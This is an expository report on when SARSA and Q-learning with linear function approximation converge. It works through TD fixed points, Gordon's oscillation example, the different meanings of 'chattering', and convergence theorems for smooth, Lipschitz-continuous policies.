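# Exact and approximate convergence in reinforcement learning with function approximation

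## What it means for a learning algorithm to converge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Many of its algorithms keep numerical estimates of how good each action is and correct them a little after every step. Such an algorithm converges if the estimates approach fixed values. Researchers have known since the 1990s under what conditions this happens for an agent that only evaluates one fixed way of behaving. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to its estimates is harder to analyse. Its estimates may never stop changing, in which case researchers try to prove other things about them.

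### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a new state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. Here the sets of states and actions are finite, and no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

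The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Estimating q_π for a given policy is called policy evaluation. Control is the search for a policy whose action values are as high as possible for every state and action, and the policy changes during learning.

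True action values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a pair (s, a) equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next pair (s′, a′). Estimates usually violate it. The size of the violation on one observed step is the temporal-difference (TD) error,

δ = r + γ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a).

SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, adds αδ to the estimate q(s, a) after each step, where α is a small step size. It is named after the data each update uses: s, a, r, s′, a′. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces q(s′, a′) in the TD error with the largest estimate available in the next state, max_b q(s′, b). SARSA therefore estimates the value of the policy the agent is following ("on-policy"), whereas Q-learning is designed to estimate the value of the best policy, even when the agent follows another one ("off-policy").

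In the tabular case, where the agent stores a separate estimate for every state-action pair, Q-learning converges under suitable step sizes and SARSA converges under suitable assumptions on the policy, as *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) summarises. SARSA's policy has to keep trying every action while becoming greedy in the limit.

### Linear features and the policies built on them

Tables become impractical when there are very many states. Linear function approximation replaces the table with a list of features x(s, a), which are fixed numbers describing the pair, and a list of adjustable weights w. The estimate is the weighted sum x(s, a)ᵀw. The two updates become

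SARSA: w ← w + α [r + γ x(s′, a′)ᵀw − x(s, a)ᵀw] x(s, a)

Q-learning: w ← w + α [r + γ max_b x(s′, b)ᵀw − x(s, a)ᵀw] x(s, a)

The term in brackets is again the TD error, and the final x(s, a) spreads the correction over the weights in proportion to their features. Since state-action pairs share weights, correcting the estimate for one changes the estimates for others. This lets the agent generalise, which is the purpose of the method, but it also makes convergence difficult.

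In control the agent needs a rule that turns the current estimates into a policy. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, call this rule the policy improvement operator and give the two common choices. With n actions, an epsilon-greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε + ε/n and every other action with probability ε/n. An epsilon-softmax policy uses

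π(a|s) = ε/n + (1 − ε) exp(q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(s, b)/τ),

where τ > 0 is the temperature. A low temperature makes the policy favour the better-looking action sharply.

When two actions have estimated values of 1.0 and 1.1 and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy policy chooses the second with probability 0.95. If the second estimate falls to 0.99, that probability drops to 0.05. An epsilon-softmax policy at temperature τ = 1 chooses the second action with probability 0.52, which the same change lowers to just under 0.5. At τ = 0.01 and the original estimates, the softmax probability is 0.95, almost the same as under epsilon-greedy, but it still changes continuously. The policy Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the most an action probability can change per unit change in the weights. For epsilon-softmax with features of about unit size, it is of order (1 − ε)/τ. An epsilon-greedy policy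 has no finite constant because its probabilities jump. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the limit of softmax policies whose constants grow without bound.

### Why evaluating a fixed policy converges

Hold the policy fixed, and SARSA reduces to linear TD learning, an algorithm for policy evaluation. Average its update over the pairs that the policy visits in the long run, and the result is linear in the weights: α(Aw + b), with

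A = XᵀD(γP − I)X and b = XᵀDR.

Here the rows of X are the feature vectors, D is a diagonal matrix of long-run visit frequencies, P holds the transition probabilities between pairs under the policy, I is the identity matrix and R lists the rewards. The algorithm can settle only where the mean update is zero, which is at the TD fixed point, w_TD = −A⁻¹b.

Convergence rests on the matrix A being negative definite, which means that yᵀAy < 0 for every non-zero vector y. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gives the consequence in one line. Since A w_TD + b = 0,

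(w − w_TD)ᵀ(Aw + b) = (w − w_TD)ᵀA(w − w_TD) ≤ −η‖w − w_TD‖²

for some η > 0. Wherever the weights are, the mean update has a component pointing back towards w_TD, and the pull grows with the distance.

A has this property because the data come from the policy under evaluation. *TD(0) with linear function approximation* (Szepesvári, 2023) gives a short argument for state values that carries over to state-action pairs. The size of a value function here is the square root of its average squared value, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. Averaging over the policy's next step cannot increase this size, because one more step does not change the long-run visiting frequencies. Discounting then multiplies the size by γ. The Bellman target generally lies outside what the features can express, so the algorithm in effect projects it to the nearest expressible function, and projection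 cannot increase the size either. Together, these operations shrink the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times what it was, and a map that does this has exactly one fixed point, the solution of the projected Bellman equation. Szepesvári also shows that the error at this fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve.

*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) proved that the actual noisy algorithm converges to this point with probability one. The result requires linearly independent features and step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that the weights can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise averages out. Step sizes proportional to 1/t satisfy both conditions.

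The arithmetic is easy to follow with two states and a single action in each. State 1 has the feature 1 and state 2 has the feature 2, so one weight w gives the estimates w and 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads to either state with equal probability and pays a reward of 1 on every step. With γ = 0.9 the agent spends a third of its time in state 1, and

A = ⅓ · 1 · (0.9 · 2 − 1) + ⅔ · 2 · (0.9 · 1.5 − 2) = −0.6, b = 1.33, and w_TD = 2.22.

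Convergence to a point does not by itself make the estimates good. Here they settle at 2.22 and 4.44, while the true values are 6.21 and 6.90, which no single weight can match. The weighted error at the fixed point is 3.05, within the guaranteed bound of 15 but about twice the 1.50 that the best possible weight achieves.

If the algorithm instead updates state 1 nine times out of ten, regardless of how often the agent would visit it, the same sum gives A = +0.59. The mean update now increases a positive weight, and with a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 passes 300 within a hundred mean updates. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) explained that the counterexamples known at the time drew states with frequencies unrelated to the dynamics of the process. Researchers still test for negative definiteness, and *Convergence of off-policy TD(0)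 with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) calls it the core requirement.

Zhang has since proved in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies every inference, that linear TD with a fixed policy and tabular Q-learning converge with probability one. The work was motivated by past mistakes in this literature, including a major result of a 2012 paper that was withdrawn in an erratum and a gap in the first edition of a standard textbook. The verified theorems assume a finite, aperiodic process in which every state is reachable from every other, with step sizes 1/(t + 2)^ν for ν between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. The Q-learning theorem also requires that the policy that gathers the data stay fixed. The formalization does not cover SARSA or Q-learning with a changing policy. Zhang expects that including them would take major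 changes, because the weights then affect the process that generates the data.

### What changes in control

In control, the policy depends on the weights w. The visiting frequencies and transition probabilities depend on the policy, so A and b become functions of w, and SARSA's mean update is A(w)w + b(w). Each A(w) may still be negative definite, in which case the mean update always moves the weights towards the TD fixed point of the current policy. But changing the weights changes the policy, which moves the fixed point. In Q-learning, A(w) may not even be negative definite, because the maximum in the update evaluates a greedy policy on data from a different policy. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out that results on policy evaluation do not directly establish whether updates containing this maximum are stable.

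An artificial example with two weights shows how stable pieces can add up to endless motion. (No decision process lies behind it; Gordon's example, the standard one for SARSA, has one.) Let the policy depend only on the signs of the weights, which gives four policies, and let A = −I for all four, so that each mean update points straight at the current policy's fixed point. Place the fixed points as follows:

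| Signs of the weights | Fixed point of the policy in force |
|---|---|
| +, + | (−1, 2) |
| −, + | (−2, −1) |
| −, − | (1, −2) |
| +, − | (2, 1) |

If any one of these policies were held fixed, the weights would converge. But each policy's fixed point lies in the next policy's quadrant, so the weights cross an axis on the way to it and the policy switches. If they cross one axis at distance d from the origin, they cross the next at distance 2d/(1 + d). Starting from 0.1, the distances rise through 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64 towards 1, and starting from 3, they fall towards 1. The weights therefore approach a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin and circulate around it for ever.

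### Kinds of convergence

A learning algorithm's weights can converge to a point, diverge to infinity, or behave in several intermediate ways, and theorems in this field differ in which outcome they establish. Here, ‖w_t‖ denotes the length of the weight vector after t steps.

| Outcome | Condition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence to a point | The distance from w_t to one vector goes to zero | The two-state example: w approaches 2.22 |
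| Convergence to a region | The distance from w_t to a bounded set goes to zero | The two-weight example: w approaches the diamond |
| Ultimate boundedness | limsup ‖w_t‖ ≤ C, with the same C for every start | The two-weight example, with C = 1 |
| Bounded second moment | The mean of ‖w_t‖² over all possible runs eventually stays below a constant | A weight that is 0 or 1.2 with equal chance: mean square 0.72 |
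| Divergence | ‖w_t‖ exceeds every bound | The two-state example with the wrong sampling |

The limsup is the lowest level that ‖w_t‖ eventually stays below, to within an arbitrarily small margin. Every condition except the second-moment condition concerns a single run and normally holds almost surely (with probability one).

Convergence to a point is convergence to a region that consists of one point, and convergence to a region implies ultimate boundedness as long as the region is the same for every starting point. Conversely, if limsup ‖w_t‖ ≤ C, then the distance from w_t to the ball of radius C around the origin goes to zero. A theorem about convergence to a region therefore adds to a boundedness theorem only if its region is more informative than such a ball. Ultimate boundedness is itself stronger than each run staying finite, since the bound on a single run could depend on the starting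 point and on chance. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) proves ultimate boundedness for Q-learning with a particular exploration policy, with one constant that bounds limsup ‖w_t‖ with probability one from every initial condition.

Individual runs can be unbounded even when the second moment, which is an average over runs, stays bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example with a non-negative quantity z, which can be read as ‖w‖². At step n, z shrinks by the factor 1 − n^(−3/4), and with probability 1/n it also jumps up by n^(1/4). The possible jump is therefore 10 at step 10,000 and 100 at step 100 million. The mean of z never exceeds 1, but the probabilities 1/n sum to infinity, so with probability one the jumps never stop and z eventually exceeds any bound. To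 exclude such jumps, Liu and colleagues require that the change in one step be at most proportional to the step size times z + 1, a condition that linear Q-learning meets.

A weight can converge in every run and still have an unbounded second moment. Suppose each run draws a random number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and the weight at time t equals t as long as t < 1/U and zero afterwards. The weight reaches zero in every run and stays there. But at time t it still equals t in a fraction 1/t of runs, so its mean square is t, which grows without limit.

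Showing that the average distance to a region goes to zero can be stronger than bounding the second moment. Let D be the distance from w to the ball of radius B. Outside the ball, ‖w‖² − B² = D² + 2BD. Liu and colleagues use this to show that if the mean of D² goes to zero, then the mean of ‖w‖² is at most B² in the limit. The converse is false, because the weight in the table that is 0 or 1.2 with equal chance has a mean square below 1 but lies outside the ball of radius 1 half the time. Two results on linear Q-learning by the same three researchers differ in this way. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (2025) bounds the second moment, and the 2026 paper shows that the distance to a ball goes to zero, both on average and in almost every run.

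In this report, "divergence" always means that the weights grow without bound, as they do in Baird's example for Q-learning. Zhang and colleagues use the word in this sense when they say that SARSA does not diverge, because its weights oscillate but stay finite. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) uses it more broadly for any failure to approach a solution, including weights that oscillate within a window.

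### Three regions with different causes

A plot of weights wandering inside a bounded region can have quite different explanations.

Ordinary noise is one reason the weights may not settle. With a constant step size α, they keep moving even under a fixed policy, because each new observation changes them. Near the fixed point, each step shrinks the mean squared error by a fraction proportional to α and adds noise of order α², so the two effects balance when the error is of order α. For a single weight with w ← w + α(−w + noise) and noise of unit variance, the typical distance from the fixed point is 0.23 at α = 0.1 and 0.022 at α = 0.001. This noise ball shrinks with the step size, and step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions remove it. *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mitra, 2024) proves that the weights of linear TD with a suitable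 constant step size stay bounded in expectation, even without a projection step.

Chattering has another cause, policy switching. In the two-weight example above, the diamond is the same size for every small step size, and shorter steps only make the weights take longer to go around it. Zhang and colleagues report that Gordon, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, also observed in 1996 that linear SARSA kept oscillating as the step size decayed.

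A chattering region sometimes shrinks, though it need not. Suppose a single weight is pulled towards −1 whenever it is positive and towards +1 whenever it is negative. It hops back and forth across zero in jumps about as long as the step size. With decaying steps, the weight settles at zero while the policy keeps switching. (Bertsekas reserves the word "chattering" for this case.) *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) ran linear SARSA with an epsilon-softmax policy at temperature 0.01 and decreasing step sizes, and the chattering disappeared after some time. This is weaker evidence of settling than it looks, because a softmax policy is continuous even when it is steep, so it may have a fixed point that a greedy policy lacks. Very slow circulation is also hard to distinguish from convergence in a finite run.

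The designer imposes the remaining kind of region. Some versions of these algorithms check the length of w after every update and, if it exceeds a chosen radius C, scale the vector back to length C. This keeps w inside a ball of radius C, called the projection ball. In policy evaluation, projection has mostly been used to make proofs easier. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) describes it as borrowed from the optimization literature, and both Mitra and *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) do not use it. *Online Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Data* (2023), which applies projection to Q-learning, calls it a "stability device" and notes that it eventually stops having any effect if the target lies inside the ball.

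If the algorithm would diverge without projection, the projection never stops being needed. In the two-state example with the wrong sampling, a weight projected onto a ball of radius 100 climbs to 100 and stays there. The weight converges, but to a number that the designer picked. A proof that projected weights remain in their projection ball is therefore uninformative. Zhang and colleagues' result for projected SARSA is informative because the region they find is much smaller than the projection ball, provided that the rewards are not too large.

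## How SARSA can oscillate for ever: Gordon's example

In 1996 Geoffrey Gordon described a problem with only one decision on which linear SARSA does not settle. Three years later Sutton listed the behaviour of linear SARSA among four open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, credit Gordon with first observing that SARSA can oscillate indefinitely under an epsilon-greedy policy. His example is small enough to work through by hand, and any general account of the algorithm has to be consistent with it.

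### One decision and three weights

Every episode begins in the same state, where the agent chooses between an upper and a lower action, both with a reward of 0. Each leads to a different state with a single available action, which ends the episode. The reward for this final action is −2 after the upper action and −1 after the lower one, so the lower action is better by 1. Zhang and colleagues reproduce Gordon's settings, with ε = 0.1, a constant step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 1. This discount factor causes no difficulty because every episode ends after two steps.

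The two starting actions have separate weights, w_U and w_L, but the two later states share one weight, w_S. An episode that begins with the upper action makes the changes

w_U ← w_U + α(w_S − w_U), w_S ← w_S + α(−2 − w_S),

and an episode that begins with the lower action makes the changes

w_L ← w_L + α(w_S − w_L), w_S ← w_S + α(−1 − w_S).

The features can represent the true values of the starting actions, −2 and −1, since each action has its own weight. SARSA doesn't learn them because it corrects a starting action towards the estimate for the next state, and that estimate is w_S in both cases. If the algorithm corrected w_U and w_L towards the total reward of the episode instead, it would learn −2 and −1 and prefer the lower action.

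### Two fixed points on one boundary

Suppose the agent keeps to a fixed policy that chooses the upper action with probability p. The mean update is zero when

w_S = −2p − (1 − p) = −(1 + p) and w_U = w_L = w_S.

With ε = 0.1, the greedy action has probability 0.95, so at the fixed point all three weights equal −1.95 when the upper action is greedy and −1.05 when the lower action is greedy. Each number is the average return of its policy, and neither fixed point indicates which action is better.

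The greedy action changes where w_U = w_L, and both fixed points lie exactly there. When the policy is free to change, the expected update is zero at the point at −1.95 if ties go to the upper action, and at the point at −1.05 if they go to the lower action. If the agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability, the expected update is zero when all three weights are −1.5. But an arbitrarily small change in the weights can break the tie, and the expected update to w_S then jumps.

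### What drives the switching

The agent chooses the greedy action 19 times as often as the other, so on average the weight of the greedy action moves toward w_S 19 times as fast. The effect depends on whether w_S lies below or above the two starting weights.

If w_S lies below them, the greedy action's weight falls faster until it drops below the other weight, and the action is no longer greedy. The table shows the mean updates starting from the fixed point at −1.05, with ties going to the upper action. The step size is 0.1 to make the changes visible.

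| Update | Greedy action during the update | w_U | w_L | w_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −1.050 | −1.050 | −1.050 |
| 1 | Upper | −1.050 | −1.050 | −1.140 |
| 2 | Upper | −1.059 | −1.050 | −1.221 |
| 3 | Lower | −1.059 | −1.067 | −1.204 |
| 4 | Upper | −1.073 | −1.067 | −1.279 |
| 5 | Lower | −1.074 | −1.087 | −1.256 |

In the second update, for example, w_S is 0.09 below both starting weights. The upper weight falls by 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.0086 and the lower one by 0.0005, which makes the lower action greedy. The lower weight then falls faster. As long as this alternation continues, the agent chooses each action about half the time, so w_S falls toward −1.5 and the starting weights follow.

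If w_S lies above the starting weights, the same difference in speed has the opposite effect, because the greedy action's weight rises faster and extends its lead. The lower action's lead lasts when it is greedy. If all three weights start at −1.5 and the step size is Gordon's 0.01, the mean updates bring w_S to −1.05 and w_L to −1.07 after 500 episodes, but w_U only to −1.42, since the agent tries the upper action in one episode out of twenty. After 5,000 episodes w_U has reached −1.09. When the upper action is greedy, its lead is brief, because w_S falls towards −1.95 and soon passes below the starting weights.

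Random fluctuations reverse the weights' direction at both ends of their range. Near −1.05, an upper episode lowers w_S by 0.0095 and a lower episode raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance on average, but a few exploratory upper choices close together pull w_S down, and w_L follows. Once w_U has almost caught up with w_L, such a dip is enough to put w_L below w_U, and the weights begin to fall. Near −1.5, w_S eventually rises by chance above the starting weights while the lower action is greedy, and the weights begin to climb again.

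With these settings the weights therefore circulate between roughly −1.5 and −1.05. The descent takes about a thousand episodes and the climb several thousand. A run can stay near −1.95 for a long time if w_L starts far below w_U, but once it leaves, there is no comparable path back under the mean updates, because the upper action loses its lead as soon as w_S falls below w_U.

Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, later traced such behaviour to the same cause as in the two-weight example: the algorithm takes steps towards different fixed points in different episodes. (The same paper proves that the weights nevertheless stay bounded.)

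### Dividing weight space by greedy policy

In their 1996 book on neuro-dynamic programming, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis introduced the idea of greedy regions, which helps to picture this. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) summarises their definition: a greedy region contains all value functions with the same greedy policy, and each region has an associated point, the value function of that policy. With exact values, only the optimal value function lies in its own region. Projecting value functions onto a limited set of features can create cycles between regions.

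Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, apply the idea directly to the weights. With linear features the regions are cones, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which action has the highest estimated value. There are finitely many regions, at most one for each way of assigning an action to every state. Inside a region the epsilon-greedy policy is constant, so SARSA moves toward that policy's TD fixed point, which they call the region's landmark. The mean update changes abruptly at the boundary between regions.

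The behaviour depends largely on where the landmarks lie. If a landmark lies inside its own region, the weights can settle there. If it lies in another region, as in the two-weight example with the diamond, the weights leave their current region before they reach the landmark, and the policy switches. Gordon's problem has two regions, separated by the plane w_U = w_L, and both landmarks lie on that plane.

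Young and Sutton constructed a related problem in which each landmark lies clearly on the wrong side. The agent goes left or right at the start and then passes through two more states:

| Path | First state after the choice | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Left | B, true value 0 | D, true value 1 |
| Right | C, true value 2 | E, true value 3 |

The right path is better, with a total reward of 2 against 0 for the left. But B shares a weight with E, and C shares one with D. If the agent always goes left, it learns the correct values of B and D. The estimate for C is then 1, the value of D, so going right looks better. If the agent then always goes right, it learns the correct values of C and E. The estimate for B is then 3, the value of E, while C is worth 2, so going left looks better. A method that alternates between fully evaluating a policy and choosing greedily therefore switches between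 the two paths for ever.

Unlike in Gordon's problem, this happens even if the algorithm learns from complete returns. Young and Sutton attribute it to the algorithm fitting its estimates to the states that the current policy visits, while the greedy choice also depends on estimates for states that this policy rarely or never visits. When they ran Q-learning on the problem with a constant step size of 0.05 and ε = 0.05, both its policy and its values oscillated.

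Weights can also move along a boundary. If the mean updates on both sides point towards it, the weights cross back and forth in small steps while drifting along it. Gopalan and Thoppe analyse this motion by allowing any mixture of the two updates at the boundary. This replaces the usual differential equation with a differential inclusion, which permits a set of directions at each point. The descent in Gordon's problem is a sliding motion of this kind. An equal mixture of the two updates keeps w_U and w_L equal, so the shared weight moves towards −1.5.

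### Smaller discounts and shrinking steps

According to Zhang and colleagues, Gordon found that a smaller discount factor, like a decaying step size, slows the chattering but does not stop it.

With a discount factor of γ, the starting weights move towards γw_S instead of w_S, while the updates of w_S stay the same. Dividing w_U and w_L by γ then gives the original updates and does not change which of the two is larger. A discount factor of 0.9 moves the starting weights to about −1.76 at one fixed point and −0.95 at the other, but the two weights still tie at each. If the starting weights begin at 0.9 times their original values, the policy switches in the same episodes as before. By this calculation, a smaller discount factor makes the swings of the starting weights smaller but does not slow them down.

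Decaying step sizes slow the motion, sometimes so much that an experiment could not detect it. While the lower action is greedy, the upper weight closes about two-thirds of its distance from the shared weight once the step sizes add up to 20. At a constant step size of 0.01, that takes 2,000 episodes. With step sizes of 1/t, the sum is only 14.4 after a million episodes. Smaller steps also reduce the noise that makes the weights turn back at each end of the oscillation, so they stay there longer.

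It is less clear whether the motion ever stops. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that under Robbins–Monro step sizes the three weights in Gordon's problem converge to a common value, which differs from run to run, while the policy may keep switching. (In their version, the non-greedy action has the full probability ε, so in terms of rewards the possible values range from −1.9 to −1.1 when ε = 0.1.) The conjecture conflicts with the 1996 observation as Zhang and colleagues report it.

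Their argument for it has a gap. Their theorem shows that the weights approach a set in which the limiting motion can lead from any point to any other, if arbitrarily small jumps are allowed along the way. They conjecture that only single points meet this condition in Gordon's problem. But the possible resting points form an unbroken line, and small jumps can connect any two points on it, so the whole line also meets the condition. So does the loop between −1.5 and −1.05, because a permitted mixture of updates leads away from each end. The theorem therefore allows the weights either to keep moving forever or to converge.

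### Two meanings of "chattering"

The disagreement is easy to miss because authors use "chattering" for both outcomes. Zhang and colleagues say that linear SARSA chatters when its weights keep oscillating in a bounded region, and the word has that meaning here. Bertsekas, in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses it when the weights converge but the policy keeps switching. This can happen in methods that, like SARSA, change the policy before they have finished evaluating it. An example is the single weight that moves back and forth across zero in ever smaller steps. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* uses "chattering" as another name for policy oscillation, without distinguishing the two cases.

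If Gopalan and Thoppe's conjecture were right, SARSA with decaying step sizes could chatter on Gordon's problem in Bertsekas's sense but not in the sense used here. Both kinds of chattering would look the same in a plot of the greedy action over time, so an experiment has to track the weights.

Guin and Bhatnagar did this in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, the 2025 study in which chattering disappeared. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent tries to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected total cost. They tested SARSA on Gordon's problem, starting all three weights at zero, setting ε to 0.1 and slowly reducing the step size from 0.01. They expected the weights to converge to −1.5, the value at which the two actions tie and the agent chooses them equally often.

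The result does not refute Gordon's, because Gordon used an epsilon-greedy policy and they used an epsilon-softmax one. Their plots also average five independent runs, and an average curve can be flat while the individual runs are still moving, because the peaks and valleys of different runs can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues plotted single runs for this reason, and saw chattering on the same problem with the same softmax policy and a constant step size.

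## The case for exact convergence: make the policy change smoothly

Gordon's example and the two-weight example both depend on a policy that changes abruptly. Perkins and Precup pursued the suspicion that these jumps prevent convergence. In *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, they required that small changes in the estimates produce only small changes in behaviour. If the policy is continuous, SARSA has at least one fixed point, and if the policy also changes slowly enough with the estimates, the weights converge to a fixed point. However, a policy this smooth may be unable to act on what the agent has learned.

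### Why a continuous policy has a fixed point

Let F(w) = −A(w)⁻¹b(w) be the TD fixed point of the policy that the weights w produce. SARSA can settle at w* only if w* is the TD fixed point of its own policy, that is, F(w*) = w*. According to Zhang and colleagues, de Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that such a point exists whenever the policy is continuous in the estimates, but may not exist when the policy is greedy. The two-weight example has no such point because each policy's fixed point lies in another policy's quadrant.

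Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro added a short proof of existence to *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008), in an appendix to the corrected version they posted in November 2026. They assume finitely many states and a policy that gives each of the n actions a probability of at least ε/n.

1. For every such policy, vᵀAv ≤ −c‖v‖² for all vectors v, with the same constant c > 0. The inverse of A therefore never stretches a vector by more than a factor of 1/c.
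2. Rewards and features are bounded, so the length of b(w) never exceeds some constant. Dividing this constant by c gives a radius ρ, and F(w) always lies within distance ρ of the origin.
3. F is continuous because the policy is, and it maps the ball of radius ρ into itself. Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point where it is. That point is w*.

With a single weight, the theorem means that a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to its right edge must cross the diagonal. A discontinuous curve can jump over the diagonal. For example, if the target is +1 for negative weights and −1 for positive ones, no weight equals its own target, but under any continuous version of this rule, some weight does.

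The radius ρ does not depend on how steep the policy is, so an epsilon-softmax policy has a fixed point at any temperature. In Gordon's problem, the fixed point is at −1.5, where the two actions tie.

### A fixed point need not attract the weights

Brouwer's theorem does not rule out several fixed points, and it gives no reason for the weights to approach any of them. A smoothed version of the two-weight example shows what can go wrong. In the original, the signs s₁ and s₂ of the two weights determine the current policy's fixed point, which is

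(0.5s₁ − 1.5s₂, 1.5s₁ + 0.5s₂).

We can remove the jump by replacing each sign with tanh(kw), an S-shaped function of the weight that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope k at zero. A large k approximates the original jump. For every k, the origin is now the only fixed point. Near it, the mean update changes the distance from the origin at a rate of (0.5k − 1) times that distance. Weights that start near the origin therefore return to it if k is below 2. If k is above 2, they spiral outwards and, with small steps, circulate forever, much as they did when the policy jumped.

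A convergence theorem for SARSA therefore needs a limit on the policy Lipschitz constant, written L here, as well as continuity.

### Finishing each evaluation before changing the policy

Perkins and Precup proved convergence for a version of SARSA in which the agent keeps its policy fixed until the weights have converged, then computes a new policy from them and repeats the process. Linear TD learning converges for a fixed policy, so they only had to analyze the sequence of policies.

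Suppose two policies lead to learned weights w and w′, with matrices A and A′ and vectors b and b′. Since Aw + b = 0 and A′w′ + b′ = 0,

A(w − w′) = (b′ − b) − (A − A′)w′.

If the policies are similar, they visit states with similar frequencies, so A is close to A′ and b is close to b′. The weights w′ are bounded, and A cannot shrink a vector by more than a fixed factor. Perkins and Precup conclude that the two weight vectors differ by at most a constant K times the difference between the policies. The proof requires every action to have at least some fixed minimum probability. Without this minimum, the visiting frequencies could become arbitrarily sensitive to the policy.

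Each round then multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most a constant times LK. If L is small enough, this factor is below 1, so every round brings the two policies closer together. The map from one policy to the next is therefore a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and the agent converges to it from any initial policy.

In the smoothed two-weight example, one complete round multiplies a small distance from the origin by 1.58k, so the method converges only if k is below 0.63. Ordinary SARSA with small steps, started near the origin, returns to it for any k below 2. Waiting for each evaluation to finish shrinks the range of k that gives convergence, because the weights move all the way to a target that changes as they approach it. Perkins and Precup also report constructing an example in which the policy is Lipschitz continuous but too steep for their algorithm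 to converge.

### Changing the policy at every step

Ordinary SARSA changes its policy after every update. Theorem 2 of Melo and colleagues covers this case for a finite set of states. Under the theorem, the weights converge with probability one if L is below some threshold L₀ > 0 and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

The proof first replaces the noisy updates with their mean. With such step sizes, the weights eventually follow the solutions of the differential equation dw/dt = A(w)w + b(w), whose right-hand side is the mean update. If all solutions approach one point, SARSA's weights converge to that point.

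Let w* be a fixed point, which exists by the argument above, and let e = w − w* be the current error. Subtracting A(w*)w* + b(w*) = 0 from the mean update and regrouping gives

½ d‖e‖²/dt = eᵀA(w)e + eᵀ[A(w) − A(w*)]w* + eᵀ[b(w) − b(w*)].

The first term is the pull on the weights if the policy stayed fixed. It is at most −c‖e‖², where c is (1 − γ) times a number that measures how well the agent's behaviour distinguishes the features. Melo and colleagues get a single c by taking the worst case over all policies that give each action a probability of at least ε/n.

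The other two terms appear because the policy at w differs from the policy at w*. A smooth policy limits them. The matrix A changes by at most c_A‖e‖ and the vector b by at most c_b‖e‖, where c_A and c_b are both proportional to L. Since w* is no longer than ρ, the two terms together are at most λ‖e‖², with λ = c_Aρ + c_b. Therefore

d‖e‖²/dt ≤ −2(c − λ)‖e‖².

If λ < c, the distance to w* shrinks exponentially from every starting point, which also means that there can be no second fixed point. Neither c nor ρ depends on L, so making the policy smoother lowers λ without weakening the pull. (Smaller rewards lower λ too.)

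This is essentially Perkins and Precup's condition, since their K also divides the sensitivity of A and b by the strength of A. In the smoothed two-weight example, c = 1, A never changes, and c_b = 1.58k, so the theorem guarantees convergence for k below 0.63. The origin attracts nearby weights up to k = 2, though, and Melo and colleagues stress that their conditions are only sufficient.

These theorems assume a process that continues indefinitely, but Gordon's problem ends after two steps. *Convergence of SARSA with linear function approximation* (Palmborg, 2023) proves convergence for tasks that end, using a version of SARSA that updates its weights and policy at the end of each episode. The proof replaces long-run visiting frequencies with the expected number of visits before the episode ends, and again requires a sufficiently small Lipschitz constant. Gordon's problem with a softmax policy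 meets the other assumptions if the discount factor is below 1, because discounting is equivalent to a small chance of ending at every step.

For Gordon's discount factor of 1 and an epsilon-softmax policy with temperature τ, a direct calculation shows that the mean updates shrink the gap between the two starting weights as long as the shared weight exceeds their average by less than τ/(1 − ε). Once all the weights lie between −2 and −1, they stay there, so the shared weight can exceed that average by at most 1. With ε = 0.1, any temperature above 0.9 therefore makes the policy smooth enough to close the gap and bring the weights to −1.5.

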